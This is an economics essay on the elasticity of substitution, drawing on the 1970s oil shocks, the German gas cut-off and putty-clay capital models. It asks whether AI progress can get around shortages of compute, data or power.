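# Replacing one scarce input with another: can AI scaling get around shortages of compute, data or power?

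## What it means to replace one input with another

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several inputs. An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the program's output fits a large body of examples. The examples are the training data, and the arithmetic operations needed to adjust the parameters are the training compute. A finished model needs further operations, called inference compute, for every answer it produces. Developers also use experimental compute for trial runs and research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) combine all of these inputs in one model of AI progress, together with research labour and algorithmic efficiency, which they define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level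 of capability. All compute requires chips and the electric power to run them.

When compute, data or power runs short, using more of the others might make up for some or all of the shortage. Economists have long studied the same problem with land, labour, machines and fuel. They use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another.

The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent and output stays the same. For example, a farmer can grow the same wheat harvest on less land by spreading more fertiliser. If the rent of land rises by 10% relative to the price of fertiliser, and the farmer responds by using 5% more fertiliser per hectare to grow the same harvest, σ is 0.5. If the farmer instead used 20% more fertiliser per hectare, σ would be 2. A bus company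 that needs one driver for each bus has a σ of 0, because it cannot reduce the number of drivers per bus however much wages rise.

### The formula and its ceiling

A production function is a formula for the output that given amounts of inputs yield. Almost all the production functions in empirical use before the 1960s had σ built in at zero or at one, as Solow (1964), in *Capital, Labor, and Income in Manufacturing*, complained. The alternative came from a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow himself, whose collaboration *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) reconstructs from archives. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution: σ can have any value from zero upwards, but it has the same value at every mix of the inputs. In the notation of Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025),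 a research note on how fast AI could improve itself, the formula is

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, K and L are the amounts of the two inputs, and α is the weight of K. The exponent ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ, since ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0 the formula describes fixed proportions, or Leontief production, as when extra buses carry no more passengers without extra drivers. Inputs with σ between 0 and 1 are complements. More of either one always raises output somewhat, but a shortage of one caps it. Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and adding more of just one can raise output without limit. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, output has no cap either, but returns diminish. With equal weights, a hundred times as much of one input yields ten times the output.

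The formula caps output when the inputs are complements. If K stays at 1 while L grows, the term containing L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and output approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.4 (σ about 0.71), the cap is 2^2.5, so output never exceeds about 5.7 times its starting level, however much L grows. At ρ = −0.2 (σ about 0.83), the cap is 2^5, or 32 times the starting level. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, for equal weights, when one input stays fixed and the other grows.

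| Growth of the other input | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| without limit | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Output can approach its ceiling slowly as one input grows. At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold increase in one input brings output to only about a third of the ceiling, so a producer might increase that input by several orders of magnitude before the ceiling became a noticeable constraint.

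The ceiling depends heavily on the weights as well as on σ. Forethought treats α as less important than ρ and sets it at one half throughout. But α is the fixed input's share of total cost at the starting point, and there is no general reason for that share to be a half. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 if the fixed input accounts for half the cost, 32 if it accounts for a quarter, and about 2 if it accounts for three quarters.

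### Three things that go by the name of substitution

People use the word "substitution" loosely, but σ in the strict sense measures only changes in the mix of inputs using known methods. The farmer already knows how to grow wheat with a lot of fertiliser or a little, and a change in prices makes one method cheaper than the other. Switching requires no new invention, though it may require different equipment.

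Inventing a method that needs less of the scarce input is different from replacing it with another input. Solow describes this kind of technical advance as 0.8 machine-hours now doing what one machine-hour could do last year. In the formula, this means multiplying K by 1.25 while the number of machines stays the same. For any σ below 1, an invention that halves the need for the fixed input doubles the highest output that input allows. Better algorithms reduce the need for compute in this way. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold fall by 2026 in the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

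A user can also keep the same method and get the same service from another source. Germany bought about half of its imported gas from Russia until the late summer of 2022, when Russia all but stopped sending gas to Europe by pipeline. Germany responded partly by buying gas from other suppliers, according to *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024). A furnace works the same on Norwegian gas as on Russian gas. A case with a little more engineering is Brazil's expansion of sugar-cane plantations for ethanol during the oil shock of the 1970s, which Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) recalls. The limit here is how much the other source can deliver, not σ between gas and other inputs. In Germany's case, the number of terminals for liquefied gas set that limit at first.

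An economy can make these substitutions even where no single plant can. A chemical plant that needs gas as a raw material may have a σ close to zero, but its customers may still import the chemical from a country with plenty of gas. *Supplement to "What If?"* (2022), a companion to the German study, calls looking only inside the plant an "engineering view" of substitution and criticizes it as too narrow. Importing doesn't solve a worldwide shortage, however, because no foreign supplier has enough gas.

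Statistical estimates seldom separate these things, which is one reason they depend so much on how long people have to adjust. *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), which contains the German study's calculations, draws on a literature survey by Labandeira and colleagues. For energy in general, each 1% rise in price reduces demand by about 0.22% within a year and about 0.58% over longer periods. For natural gas, the figures are 0.18% and 0.68%. If the price and quantity of the other inputs stay fixed, these numbers are also estimates of σ. All of them are below 1, which would make energy a complement to the other inputs even in the long run, though a much less rigid one than in the short run.

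The short-run and long-run figures differ partly because people take time to replace equipment and, presumably, to invent new methods. According to Forethought's summary, the economist Charles Jones proposed in 2003 that people who suddenly have more of one input first run into the limits of their existing methods, then devise new ones that suit the new balance. If he is right, a long-run σ partly reflects what people managed to invent in a particular period, and the next shortage may not lead to equally good inventions.

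### Two diagnostics

Economists can't observe σ directly, but they can infer it from how spending responds to prices. When the price of one input rises relative to another, producers pay more for each unit but buy relatively fewer units. If σ is 0.5 and the relative price doubles, the relative quantity falls by only about 29%, so relative spending on the input rises by 41%. If σ is 1, the two effects cancel and relative spending stays the same. If σ is 2, relative spending halves. So σ is below 1 if an input's share of cost rises with its relative price, and above 1 if the share falls.

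Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this reasoning to AI companies, where compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their estimate of σ is either 2.58 or about −0.10, depending on how they count compute, and the question is still disputed.

The test assumes that methods have stayed the same. Solow's analysis shows that when two inputs are complements, an invention that makes each unit of one input do more lowers that input's share of cost, just as a larger supply would. A fall in an expensive input's share may therefore mean that the input is easy to replace, or that it is hard to replace but an invention has made each unit do more. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of how methods have changed.

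The other diagnostic estimates how much a shortage will reduce output, which is the more urgent question. For a small shortage, the percentage loss of output is roughly the input's share of cost times the percentage of the input lost. This is because a firm that minimises its costs buys each input until the last euro spent on it adds as much output as the last euro spent on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues prove that, under cost minimisation and constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output), an input's share of cost equals the percentage change in output from a one-percent change in that input.

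Gas, oil and coal made up about 4% of German national spending before the cut-off. *Appendix to “What if?”* calculates the effect of losing 10% of this energy. At σ = 1 the rule holds almost exactly, and output falls by 0.4%. At σ = 0 output falls by the full 10%, because a tenth of the country's workers and machines would have no energy to work with. Most of the German debate was in effect about where between these two figures the loss would fall.

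For larger shocks the appendix adds a correction:

loss of output ≈ (cost share × percentage lost) + ½ × (rise in cost share × percentage lost)

A steep rise in an input's share of cost is the sign of a low σ, and it also shows how much the simple rule understates the damage. In a deliberately extreme case, Germany loses 30% of its energy imports and their share of national spending triples from 2.5% to 7.5%. The simple rule gives a loss of 0.75%, and the correction for the rising share adds another 0.75%, for a total of 1.5%. For the loss to be much larger, the share would have to rise to levels that the economists thought absurd. At σ = 0 exactly, energy would take all of national income and wages would fall to zero.

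Raising σ even slightly above zero makes a great difference. With σ at 0.04, well below nearly all the estimates in the literature, the appendix finds that a 10% cut in energy reduces output by 1.5%, much nearer to 0.4% than to 10%. The actual outcome was broadly in line with this. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) reports that gas consumption fell by about 20%, and by 26% in industry, while the economy contracted mildly for one quarter and then stagnated. Output in energy-intensive industries fell sharply. Bachmann and colleagues, who had predicted a loss of 0.5% to 3% of gross domestic product, compare the result with the consensus forecast of spring 2022 and find a gap that reached 3% after one year. They are assessing their own prediction, but they use someone else's forecast as the baseline, and the comparison attributes everything that went wrong that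 year to the loss of gas.

The simple rule gives a small loss for the German gas shortage because energy was only 4% of spending. Compute is probably a much larger share of AI developers' spending, so the rule is not reassuring about a compute shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If compute accounts for most of the rest, the rule puts the loss from a 10% shortage of compute at around 6%, before any correction for a low σ.

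### From small changes to large ones

Changes in AI inputs are also usually much larger than a 10% shortage. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Arguments about what could replace compute often involve a thousand or a million times as much of some other input. The cost-share rule doesn't work for changes this large, because the shares themselves change. The CES formula gives an answer only if σ is known, and the estimates of σ come from data covering much smaller changes. Forethought points out that the ratio of labour to capital in those data often varies only about twofold, and it calls extrapolating from there to several orders of magnitude "truly heroic".

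In the first row of the table, doubling one input raises output 1.38-fold at σ = 0.71, 1.40-fold at σ = 0.83 and 1.41-fold at σ = 1. These figures lie within about 2.5% of one another, so errors in measuring output or prices can easily hide the differences. Yet however much that input grows, output can rise at most 5.7-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second, while in the third it has no ceiling. Even excellent data on a twofold change may therefore not be enough to determine σ.

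Even a perfect estimate of σ at today's mix of inputs might not hold at other mixes, because σ is only assumed to be constant. Forethought observes that economists use the CES form more for its convenient mathematical properties than for its fit to evidence, and *Appendix to “What if?”* grants that σ is hard to pin down for large changes even in the well-studied case of energy. Forethought uses this doubt to question low ceilings borrowed from manufacturing, which seems fair, but it is an equally good reason to question a confident σ of 1. At that value, the formula allows any level of output from a tiny amount of the scarce input, given enough of the other, and no data on twofold changes could show that a real process behaves like that.

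## How economies came to use less oil after 1973 and 1979

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and several other countries that supported Israel. Within three months the price of crude rose from about $3 to nearly $12 a barrel. The Iranian revolution of 1978–79 then took much of Iran's oil off the market, and by the end of 1980, when Iran and Iraq were at war, a barrel cost more than $30. Each interruption removed less than a tenth of the world's oil supply, but the dollar price rose about tenfold in seven years and stayed far above its old level until 1986. The two shocks therefore show how economies respond to a severe, long scarcity.

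The United States, Japan and Western Europe all burned less oil in 1985 than in 1973, although their economies had grown. Power companies contributed by switching from oil to other fuels. Oil supplied about 17% of American electricity in 1973 and about 4% in 1985. France built nuclear power stations until they produced about two thirds of its electricity. Japan used nuclear, coal and gas plants to cut oil's share of its electricity from roughly three quarters to less than a third. Cars, lorries and aircraft had no comparable substitute for oil.

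A power station that burns coal instead of oil saves oil but not energy. Such switching is hard to see in American carbon emissions. Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, finds that emissions per unit of output fell by more than 60% between 1971 and 2011, almost entirely because people used less energy per unit of output. Emissions per unit of primary energy, meaning fuel as it comes out of the ground, fell by only about 10%. That small fall can hide a lot of switching, since replacing oil with coal raises emissions and replacing it with nuclear power lowers them. Still, the main change in the United States was that the economy needed less energy per unit of output.

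### Splitting the fall in energy use

Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of gross domestic product (GDP). It falls when people use energy more efficiently, but also when an economy produces more insurance and less steel. A recession affects energy intensity much less than total energy use, because GDP falls too.

Metcalf (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of Energy Intensity and Its Determinants*, separates changes in efficiency from changes in the mix of activities. He divides American energy use among homes, commerce, industry and transport, and measures the activity in each, for example by value added in industry and miles driven in transport. He then calculates how energy intensity would have changed if only the mix of activities had shifted, and how it would have changed if only the energy used per unit of activity had changed. The results depend slightly on whether he uses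 the first or the last year's figures as weights, so he takes the geometric mean of both. Multiplying the two indexes then gives the exact change in energy intensity. In the table, 1970 equals 1 and a lower figure means less energy.

| Year | Energy intensity | Effect of efficiency | Effect of the mix of activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1973 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| 1979 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
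| 1985 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 1993 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 2003 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of GDP, fell by 28% in the United States between 1973 and 1985. Efficiency alone would have lowered it by 24% and the changing mix of economic activity by 4%, so efficiency accounts for roughly 85% of the fall. The shift towards services and other activities that use less energy mattered more later, and Metcalf estimates that efficiency contributed about three quarters of the fall over the whole period to 2003. If energy intensity had stayed at its 1970 level, the country would have used almost 90% more energy in 2003 than it did.

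"Efficiency" here means any fall in energy use per unit of activity within one of the four sectors, so it includes a shift in manufacturing from aluminium to electronics. Metcalf tests how much this matters by splitting manufacturing into its main branches for 1974 to 1997, and efficiency still accounts for 82% of the fall. A finer breakdown can change the result more. *Structural Change and U.S. Energy Use* estimates that, from 1997 to 2006, shifts among detailed industries had more than twice the effect of shifts among five broad sectors.

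The results also depend on what a study counts as activity. *Energy savings and structural changes in the U.S. economy* divides energy use among thirty purposes, such as heating homes and driving cars. By its measure, American energy use per unit of GDP fell by 3.1% a year between 1973 and 1985. Lower energy use for each purpose contributed 1.7 percentage points, or just over half. Most of the rest arose because GDP grew faster than the things that use energy, such as the floor area of homes, the number of appliances and the amount of driving. Metcalf measures activity in homes by consumer spending. If a family spends more each year but stays in the same house, its heating uses less energy per dollar of spending, which he counts as a gain in efficiency but a study that measures floor area does not.

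The economist Ian Sue Wing studied the same decline industry by industry and attributes even less of it to efficiency. In *Explaining the declining energy intensity of the U.S. economy* (2008), he concludes that the changing mix of industries was the main cause over the last 40 years of the twentieth century, although efficiency within industries mattered more after 1980.

Sue Wing and Metcalf disagree partly because their studies cover different periods. *Explaining Long-Run Changes in the Energy Intensity of the US Economy* (Sue Wing and Eckaus, 2004) used data on 35 industries and found that energy use per unit of output rose within individual industries from 1960 until the mid-1970s, but a shift towards lighter industries offset the rise. After 1980 the mix of industries had little effect, and energy use within industries fell. A study that begins in 1960 will therefore find a smaller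 contribution from efficiency than one that begins in 1970. In Metcalf's calculation for individual states, which covers 1960 to 2001, the average contribution of efficiency is only 64%. But the dates may not explain the whole disagreement, because Metcalf found that his indexes and Sue Wing's moved closely together and still called their different conclusions an unsolved puzzle.

Efficiency explains between just over half and about 85% of the fall in American energy intensity during the years of high prices. I would not try to narrow this range, because the difference depends mostly on definitions.

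### Measuring energy-saving technology

*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses American data beginning in 1949 to try to separate substitution from invention.

They use a nested CES function, which is one production function inside another. The inner one combines machines and labour into a single bundle, X, with σ = 1. The outer one combines this bundle with fossil energy, E:

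Y = [(1 − γ)·(A·X)^ρ + γ·(Aₑ·E)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight of energy, A is how much work each unit of the bundle of machines and labour does, and Aₑ is how much each unit of energy does. If every engine and furnace needed half as much fuel for the same work, Aₑ would double. The economists bundled machines and labour together because both kept fairly stable shares of income through the oil shocks. If they had paired energy with only one of them, the formula would have implied sharp changes in those shares.

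If markets are competitive and firms minimise their costs, energy's share of output, s, is

s = γ·(Aₑ·E/Y)^ρ

Statistics exist for output, energy use and energy's share. Given a value of σ, and so of ρ, anyone can rearrange the equation to find the state of energy-saving technology in each year:

Aₑ = (Y/E)·(s/γ)^(1/ρ)

The value of γ only sets the scale of Aₑ, so the estimated changes in Aₑ depend on the choice of σ. Energy's share of American output rose and fell almost in step with the price of energy, which suggests a σ far below 1. If the price doubles within a year while firms use as much energy per unit of output as before, energy's share doubles too. At σ = 0.5, 1/ρ is −1, and the formula implies that energy-saving technology, Aₑ, halves in that year. This is implausible, because engineers do not lose their knowledge when oil becomes expensive. At σ = 0.02, 1/ρ is about −0.02, and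 the same doubling of the share lowers Aₑ by only 1.4%.

For this reason, Hassler and colleagues first assume a σ of 0.02. They later estimate σ together with the rest of their model, and get 0.054 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. With σ at 0.02, energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54% a year from 1973 to 2009. At the later rate, a given amount of energy supports about two and a half times as much output after 36 years. The same acceleration after 1973 appears for any σ between 0 and about 0.05.

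With σ this low, however, the correction for energy's share almost disappears from the formula, and Aₑ is nearly equal to Y/E, or output per unit of energy. The method therefore attributes nearly all of the fall in energy intensity to technology, including whatever part came from smaller cars, new equipment of familiar design or the growth of services. Hassler and colleagues repeat the calculation for manufacturing alone. Aₑ again grows faster after the shocks, though the break is less pronounced. So the growth of services can't explain all of the acceleration, but 2.54% a year is probably too high a figure for invention in the ordinary sense.

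These figures come from the working paper. The published version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021, *Journal of Political Economy*), again reports a very low short-run σ and a take-off in energy-saving technology when the oil shocks hit.

### How a σ near zero becomes a σ near one

The working paper attributes the break in 1973 to directed technical change, in which prices steer invention towards saving the expensive input. In its model, an economy has a fixed amount of research, which can improve either A or Aₑ. When energy takes a larger share of costs, saving one percent of it is worth more money, so researchers turn to saving energy.

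Without this steering, an economy with σ below 1 would be in an awkward position. Effective energy (Aₑ·E) and the effective bundle (A·X) would have to grow at exactly the same rate. Otherwise, the one that grew more slowly would become the bottleneck, and its share of national income would eventually approach 100%. With steering, a rising energy share attracts more research into saving energy, until the two grow together. Energy's long-run share then depends on the terms on which research can trade one kind of progress for the other:

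(1 − s)/s = percentage gain in the growth factor of Aₑ for each 1% given up in the growth factor of A

A growth factor is one plus the growth rate, so 2% growth is a factor of 1.02. Hassler and colleagues estimate the right-hand side at 13.7, which gives a long-run energy share of 6.8%. When they infer the trade-off from slower movements in the data, they get a share of about 14%. Both figures are higher than today's share but far below 100%.

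If the trade-off stays constant in percentage terms, the long-run production function is Cobb–Douglas. An economy can then have a σ near zero in any given year but behave over decades as though σ were 1. Casey finds no trend in the share of American output that went to fossil energy between 1971 and 2011, which is roughly consistent with this. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) uses the same contrast between a low short-run σ and a much higher long-run σ in a model of the world economy. But the long-run value reflects how easily researchers found ways to save energy in one country over about sixty years, and it would be lower for an input with less room for such improvements.

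### Prices, patents and fuel-economy rules

Energy-saving technology began to grow quickly just after the first oil shock, but the timing does not prove that prices caused the growth. American energy intensity had also fallen by a little over 1% a year in the first half of the twentieth century, so some of the later decline might have happened anyway.

Patents offer a more direct test. The economist David Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 and, as Hassler and colleagues report, estimated a long-run elasticity of energy patents with respect to energy prices of 0.35. At that elasticity, tripling the price would raise energy-saving patenting by about half. This is a clear response, though patent counts do not measure how much energy the inventions saved. Hassler and colleagues acknowledge that studies of particular technologies, including Popp's, suggest a somewhat weaker ability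 to redirect invention than their own economy-wide figures do.

Sue Wing, however, finds that innovation induced by energy prices had only a minor effect on energy intensity. He attributes the gains after 1980 to changes in equipment that is replaced slowly, especially vehicles, and to technical progress that did not depend on prices. His result and Popp's can both be true if high prices led to many patents that saved little energy. It is harder to reconcile his finding with that of Hassler and colleagues, who treat the acceleration in technical progress after 1973 as mainly a response to prices. Their measure of technology includes the new vehicles that Sue Wing counts separately, which may explain part of the difference.

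Metcalf estimates the effect of prices by comparing 46 American states from 1970 to 2001. A 10% rise in energy prices lowers energy intensity (energy use per dollar of income) by about 1% in the short run and 3% in the long run, mostly through greater efficiency rather than a different mix of activities. Energy intensity also fell as states became richer. By these estimates, even doubling energy prices would eventually lower energy intensity by less than a fifth. It fell by nearly half between 1970 and 2003, so prices alone leave a good part of the fall unexplained.

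Regulation probably explains some of the remainder. In 1975 the US Congress required each carmaker's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, roughly double the average at the time. *The Shrinking Economic Weight of Energy*, a page from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, shows that gasoline use per unit of US output was fairly constant from about 1950 into the 1970s and has since fallen by about 70%. High gasoline prices and the fuel-economy rules arrived at almost the same time, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed. The same difficulty arises with household equipment. Casey cites studies which found that the efficiency of air conditioners and gas water heaters responded to both energy prices and government rules.

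### What the adjustment cost

The American economy went through deep recessions while it made these savings. Output fell by about 3% between the end of 1973 and early 1975, and it fell again in 1980 and 1981–82. Economists still disagree about how much of these declines was due to oil.

The energy shortage alone looks too small to explain the fall in output. In the data of Hassler and colleagues, fossil energy made up a little under 3% of American output before 1973. With a share of 3% and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.02, the CES formula implies that a 1% shortage of energy raises its relative price by about two thirds and its share of output to nearly 5%, but lowers output by only 0.04%. A 10% shortage would lower output by 3.7%, which is closer to what happened, but energy would then take 84% of national income, and its actual share came nowhere near that. When σ is very low,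 a small shortage can therefore raise the price sharply without directly reducing output much.

If oil did cause the recessions, most of the damage must have come by other routes. For example, households with higher fuel bills had less to spend on other goods, and central banks raised interest rates to fight inflation. James Hamilton pointed out in 1983 that a sharp rise in the price of oil had preceded nearly every American recession since the Second World War. Robert Barsky and Lutz Kilian replied in 2002 that loose monetary policy in the early 1970s could explain both the inflation and the stagnation, and had helped to push up the price of oil itself. Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí observed that the oil price rises of the 2000s did far less harm. They suggested that other shocks had hit at the same time as those of the 1970s, and that economies had since become less dependent on oil,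 wages more flexible and monetary policy more credible. These arguments don't produce an agreed estimate of the damage oil did, but together they are a good reason not to attribute the recessions entirely to a low σ.

Redirecting research toward saving energy may also have slowed other technical progress over time. Hassler and colleagues find that technology for saving machines and labour improved more slowly from about 1970 to the mid-1980s, just as energy-saving technology began to improve faster. They see this as a sign that progress in one slows progress in the other, and note that it coincides with the slowdown in American productivity growth.

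The working paper's estimates suggest that shifting research toward saving energy was not a bad trade. Raising the growth of energy-saving technology from 0.1% to 2.54% a year lowers annual growth in the technology that saves machines and labour by about 0.2 percentage points, or roughly twice that if the trade-off is as steep as the slower movements in the data imply. American labour productivity growth fell by more than a percentage point after 1973, so the shift in research could explain only a minor part of the slowdown. Even that is uncertain, because the slowdown in the paper's series begins slightly before the first oil shock, and the model assumes a fixed total amount of research, so faster progress on energy has to slow progress elsewhere.

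### After the price fell in 1986

In early 1986 the price of oil fell by about half. If firms and households had saved energy only by switching to known methods that used less of it, they now had good reason to switch back. Metcalf's efficiency index, where lower values mean greater efficiency, fell from 0.73 in 1985 to 0.71 in 1987 and was still 0.71 in 1993. Rapid improvement had stopped, but the earlier gains remained. Later in the 1990s the index began to fall again.

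*Energy savings and structural changes in the U.S. economy* shows a similar slowdown. Using less energy for each purpose cut American energy consumption by 1.7% a year before 1985, but by only 0.8% a year from 1985 to 1994. In some industries, energy use per unit of output rose slightly in the 1990s. The decline in energy use per unit of GDP slowed from 3.1% to 1.1% a year. About half of that slowdown occurred because GDP no longer outpaced the growth of floor space, appliances and driving by as much as before, not because of changes in efficiency.

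Several things could have preserved the gains. Inventions prompted by high prices remain available after prices fall. Efficient cars and furnaces also stay in use for years, and in Casey's putty-clay model, a machine's energy needs cannot change once it is built. The fuel-economy law also remained in force. Other savings seem to have been short-lived, since Sue Wing finds that firms saved energy only temporarily by substituting among inputs they could vary quickly. Old equipment cannot fully explain the period up to 2003, because by then most cars from the early 1980s were off the road and energy intensity was even lower.

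Total American consumption of fossil fuels still grew over the following decades, though more slowly than before 1973, because output grew faster than efficiency. Greater efficiency may also have encouraged some extra driving and heating by making them cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect.

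## Equipment built for cheap energy, and why adjustment takes years

From one year to the next, people use almost as much energy when it is expensive as when it is cheap. Yet countries where energy has been expensive for decades use far less of it than countries where it has been cheap. The year-to-year pattern suggests that almost nothing can replace energy, while the difference between countries suggests that other inputs can replace much of it.

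Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero (2016), in *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand*, find a similar gap in a much wider literature. They collected nearly 2,000 estimates from 416 papers and discarded the most extreme 5%. In studies that follow energy use over time, a 1% rise in price eventually lowers energy use by 0.45% on average. In studies that compare countries, firms or households at a single date, the average is 0.86%.

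Some of this gap may have little to do with price. Cold or sparsely populated countries need more fuel, and aluminium smelters are built where electricity is cheap. But equipment probably explains much of the gap. A family with an inefficient car can drive less this month, but it can't get more miles per gallon until it buys another car. Data from one year mostly reflect how much people drive, while a comparison of countries also reflects which cars they bought.

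### Two models that fit the same data

In *Models of Energy Use*, Kehoe and Atkeson (1997) compare two models that can both reproduce the weak response of energy use to prices over time and the strong differences between countries.

Robert Pindyck and Julio Rotemberg developed the first model in 1983. In it, capital and energy are strong complements at all times, and firms can change their capital stock only gradually because rapid changes are costly. When energy becomes expensive, machines become less profitable to own, so firms slowly let their stock shrink. Energy use eventually falls a long way, but mainly because the country has fewer machines to run.

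The second is a putty-clay model, named after a material that a potter can shape only before firing. A firm ordering a new machine can choose between a cheap one that burns a lot of fuel and a more expensive one that burns less. Once the machine is in place, its fuel needs are fixed. Capital and energy are therefore complements in the short run and substitutes in the long run.

Kehoe and Atkeson then suppose that a tax doubles the price of energy. In the long run, output falls by 33% in the first model and by 5.3% in the putty-clay model. Both models fit the data on energy use, so we can't tell from those data alone which is right. Comparing countries provides a crude check. France and Germany have long taxed motor fuel far more heavily than the United States, yet in the 1990s their workers produced about as much per hour as Americans did. That is hard to reconcile with a 33% fall in output,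 although these countries differ in many other ways.

### How the putty-clay model works

An earlier paper by the same economists sets out the mechanism. Atkeson and Kehoe (1994), in *Putty-Clay Capital and Energy*, describe each machine by v, the amount of capital it has per unit of energy. A high v means an expensive, economical machine. K units of capital of type v need K/v units of energy, and together with labour L they produce

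Y = [min(K/v, E) · f(v)]^θ · L^(1−θ)

E is the energy supplied, and θ is the combined share of capital and energy in costs, set at one third. "Min" means the smaller of the two amounts. If E is larger than K/v, the extra energy is wasted, and if it is smaller, some machines stand idle. The function f(v) gives the useful work from each unit of energy. It rises with v, but by less and less, so each further saving of fuel requires more capital than the last.

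At any moment, σ between existing machines and energy is zero. When firms order new machines, they can choose any v, and the paper's calculations use a σ of 1 for that choice. The table shows what happens to national income, net of payments for imported energy, when energy starts at 5% of total costs. The middle column assumes that firms can immediately change how much energy existing machines need.

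| New energy price | Immediate effect, machines fixed | Immediate effect, machines adjustable | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | +2.6% | +3.7% | +5.3% |
| 1.5 times | −2.6% | −2.1% | −3.0% |
| 2 times | −5.3% | −3.6% | −5.1% |
| 4 times | −15.8% | −7.0% | −9.9% |
| 6 times | −26.3% | −9.0% | −12.6% |

In the first column of results, machines are fixed, so firms keep buying the same amount of energy. Doubling its price costs them another 5% of gross output, or 5.3% of the 95% left after the original energy bill. Replacing the machines eventually saves energy, but expensive energy also makes it worthwhile to own fewer machines. When the price doubles, these two effects nearly cancel, so the long-run loss is almost as large as the immediate one. Replacing machines helps much more in a severe shortage, cutting the loss by more than half when energy costs six times as much.

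In the model, doubling the energy price immediately lowers income by 5.3%, but halving it raises income by only 2.6%, because firms can't usefully burn more fuel in economical machines.

When energy becomes expensive, owners keep running an inefficient machine as long as its output covers the cost of fuel and wages, even if nobody would buy the same machine again. Atkeson and Kehoe find that if energy makes up 5% of costs, its price must rise more than sixfold before any machine stands idle. If energy makes up 15%, roughly the share they cite for manufacturing, its price must more than double. With smaller increases, owners keep their machines running and accept lower returns.

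### How long replacement takes

If a country replaces 7% of its equipment each year, 93% of the old equipment remains after one year and 86% (0.93 × 0.93) after two. The country has replaced 30% of it after five years and 52% after ten. If each new machine uses 30% less energy than the one it replaces, total energy use falls by only about 9% after five years and 15% after ten.

Growth speeds up this adjustment because a growing economy buys machines to expand as well as to replace old ones. Antosiewicz and Witajewski-Baltvilks (2019), in *Short- and Long-Run Dynamics of Energy Demand*, show that in a putty-clay model the response approaches its long-run level at a rate equal to the depreciation rate plus the growth rate. They conclude that in developed countries, better technology takes more than eight years to have half of its long-run effect on energy demand.

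Actual energy use responds faster than this. In the main estimates of Labandeira and colleagues, a 1% rise in price cuts energy use by 0.22% in the short run, about a third of the long-run cut of 0.65%. If people could save energy only by replacing 8% of their equipment a year, the rate Atkeson and Kehoe assume, the cut in the first year would be only 0.05%. In a preliminary draft, *A Theory of Energy Use*, Boucekkine, Díaz and Puch (2011) likewise argue that Atkeson and Kehoe's putty-clay model adjusts too slowly. People evidently also save energy with the equipment they have, by turning down the heating, combining journeys, or running an efficient machine for two shifts and leaving an inefficient one idle.

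The averages may be too high. Journals rarely print a study which finds that people buy more fuel when its price rises, even though chance alone should sometimes produce that result, but they readily print studies which find that people buy much less. Labandeira and colleagues report that a 2012 study of petrol which corrected for this bias found a response of only 0.09% in the short run and 0.31% in the long run, while a 2008 study had found 0.36% and 0.81%. Their own collection shows a similar pattern, with an average long-run response of 0.57% in peer-reviewed journals and 0.38% elsewhere. The long-run response is still larger than the short-run response after the correction, but it could be well below 0.65%.

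### The German gas cut-off

Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 tested how much an economy can adjust within months, before it has replaced much equipment. Russia cut deliveries through its main pipeline to 40% of capacity in June, then to about 20%, and stopped them at the end of August.

Before the cut-off, the head of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany knowingly wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Studies funded by trade unions and business associations predicted output losses of 6% to 12%. In their review of the episode, Moll and colleagues describe the reasoning behind such warnings as a cascade in which factories can't make glass without gas, there are no bottles without glass, and there is no packaged medicine without bottles.

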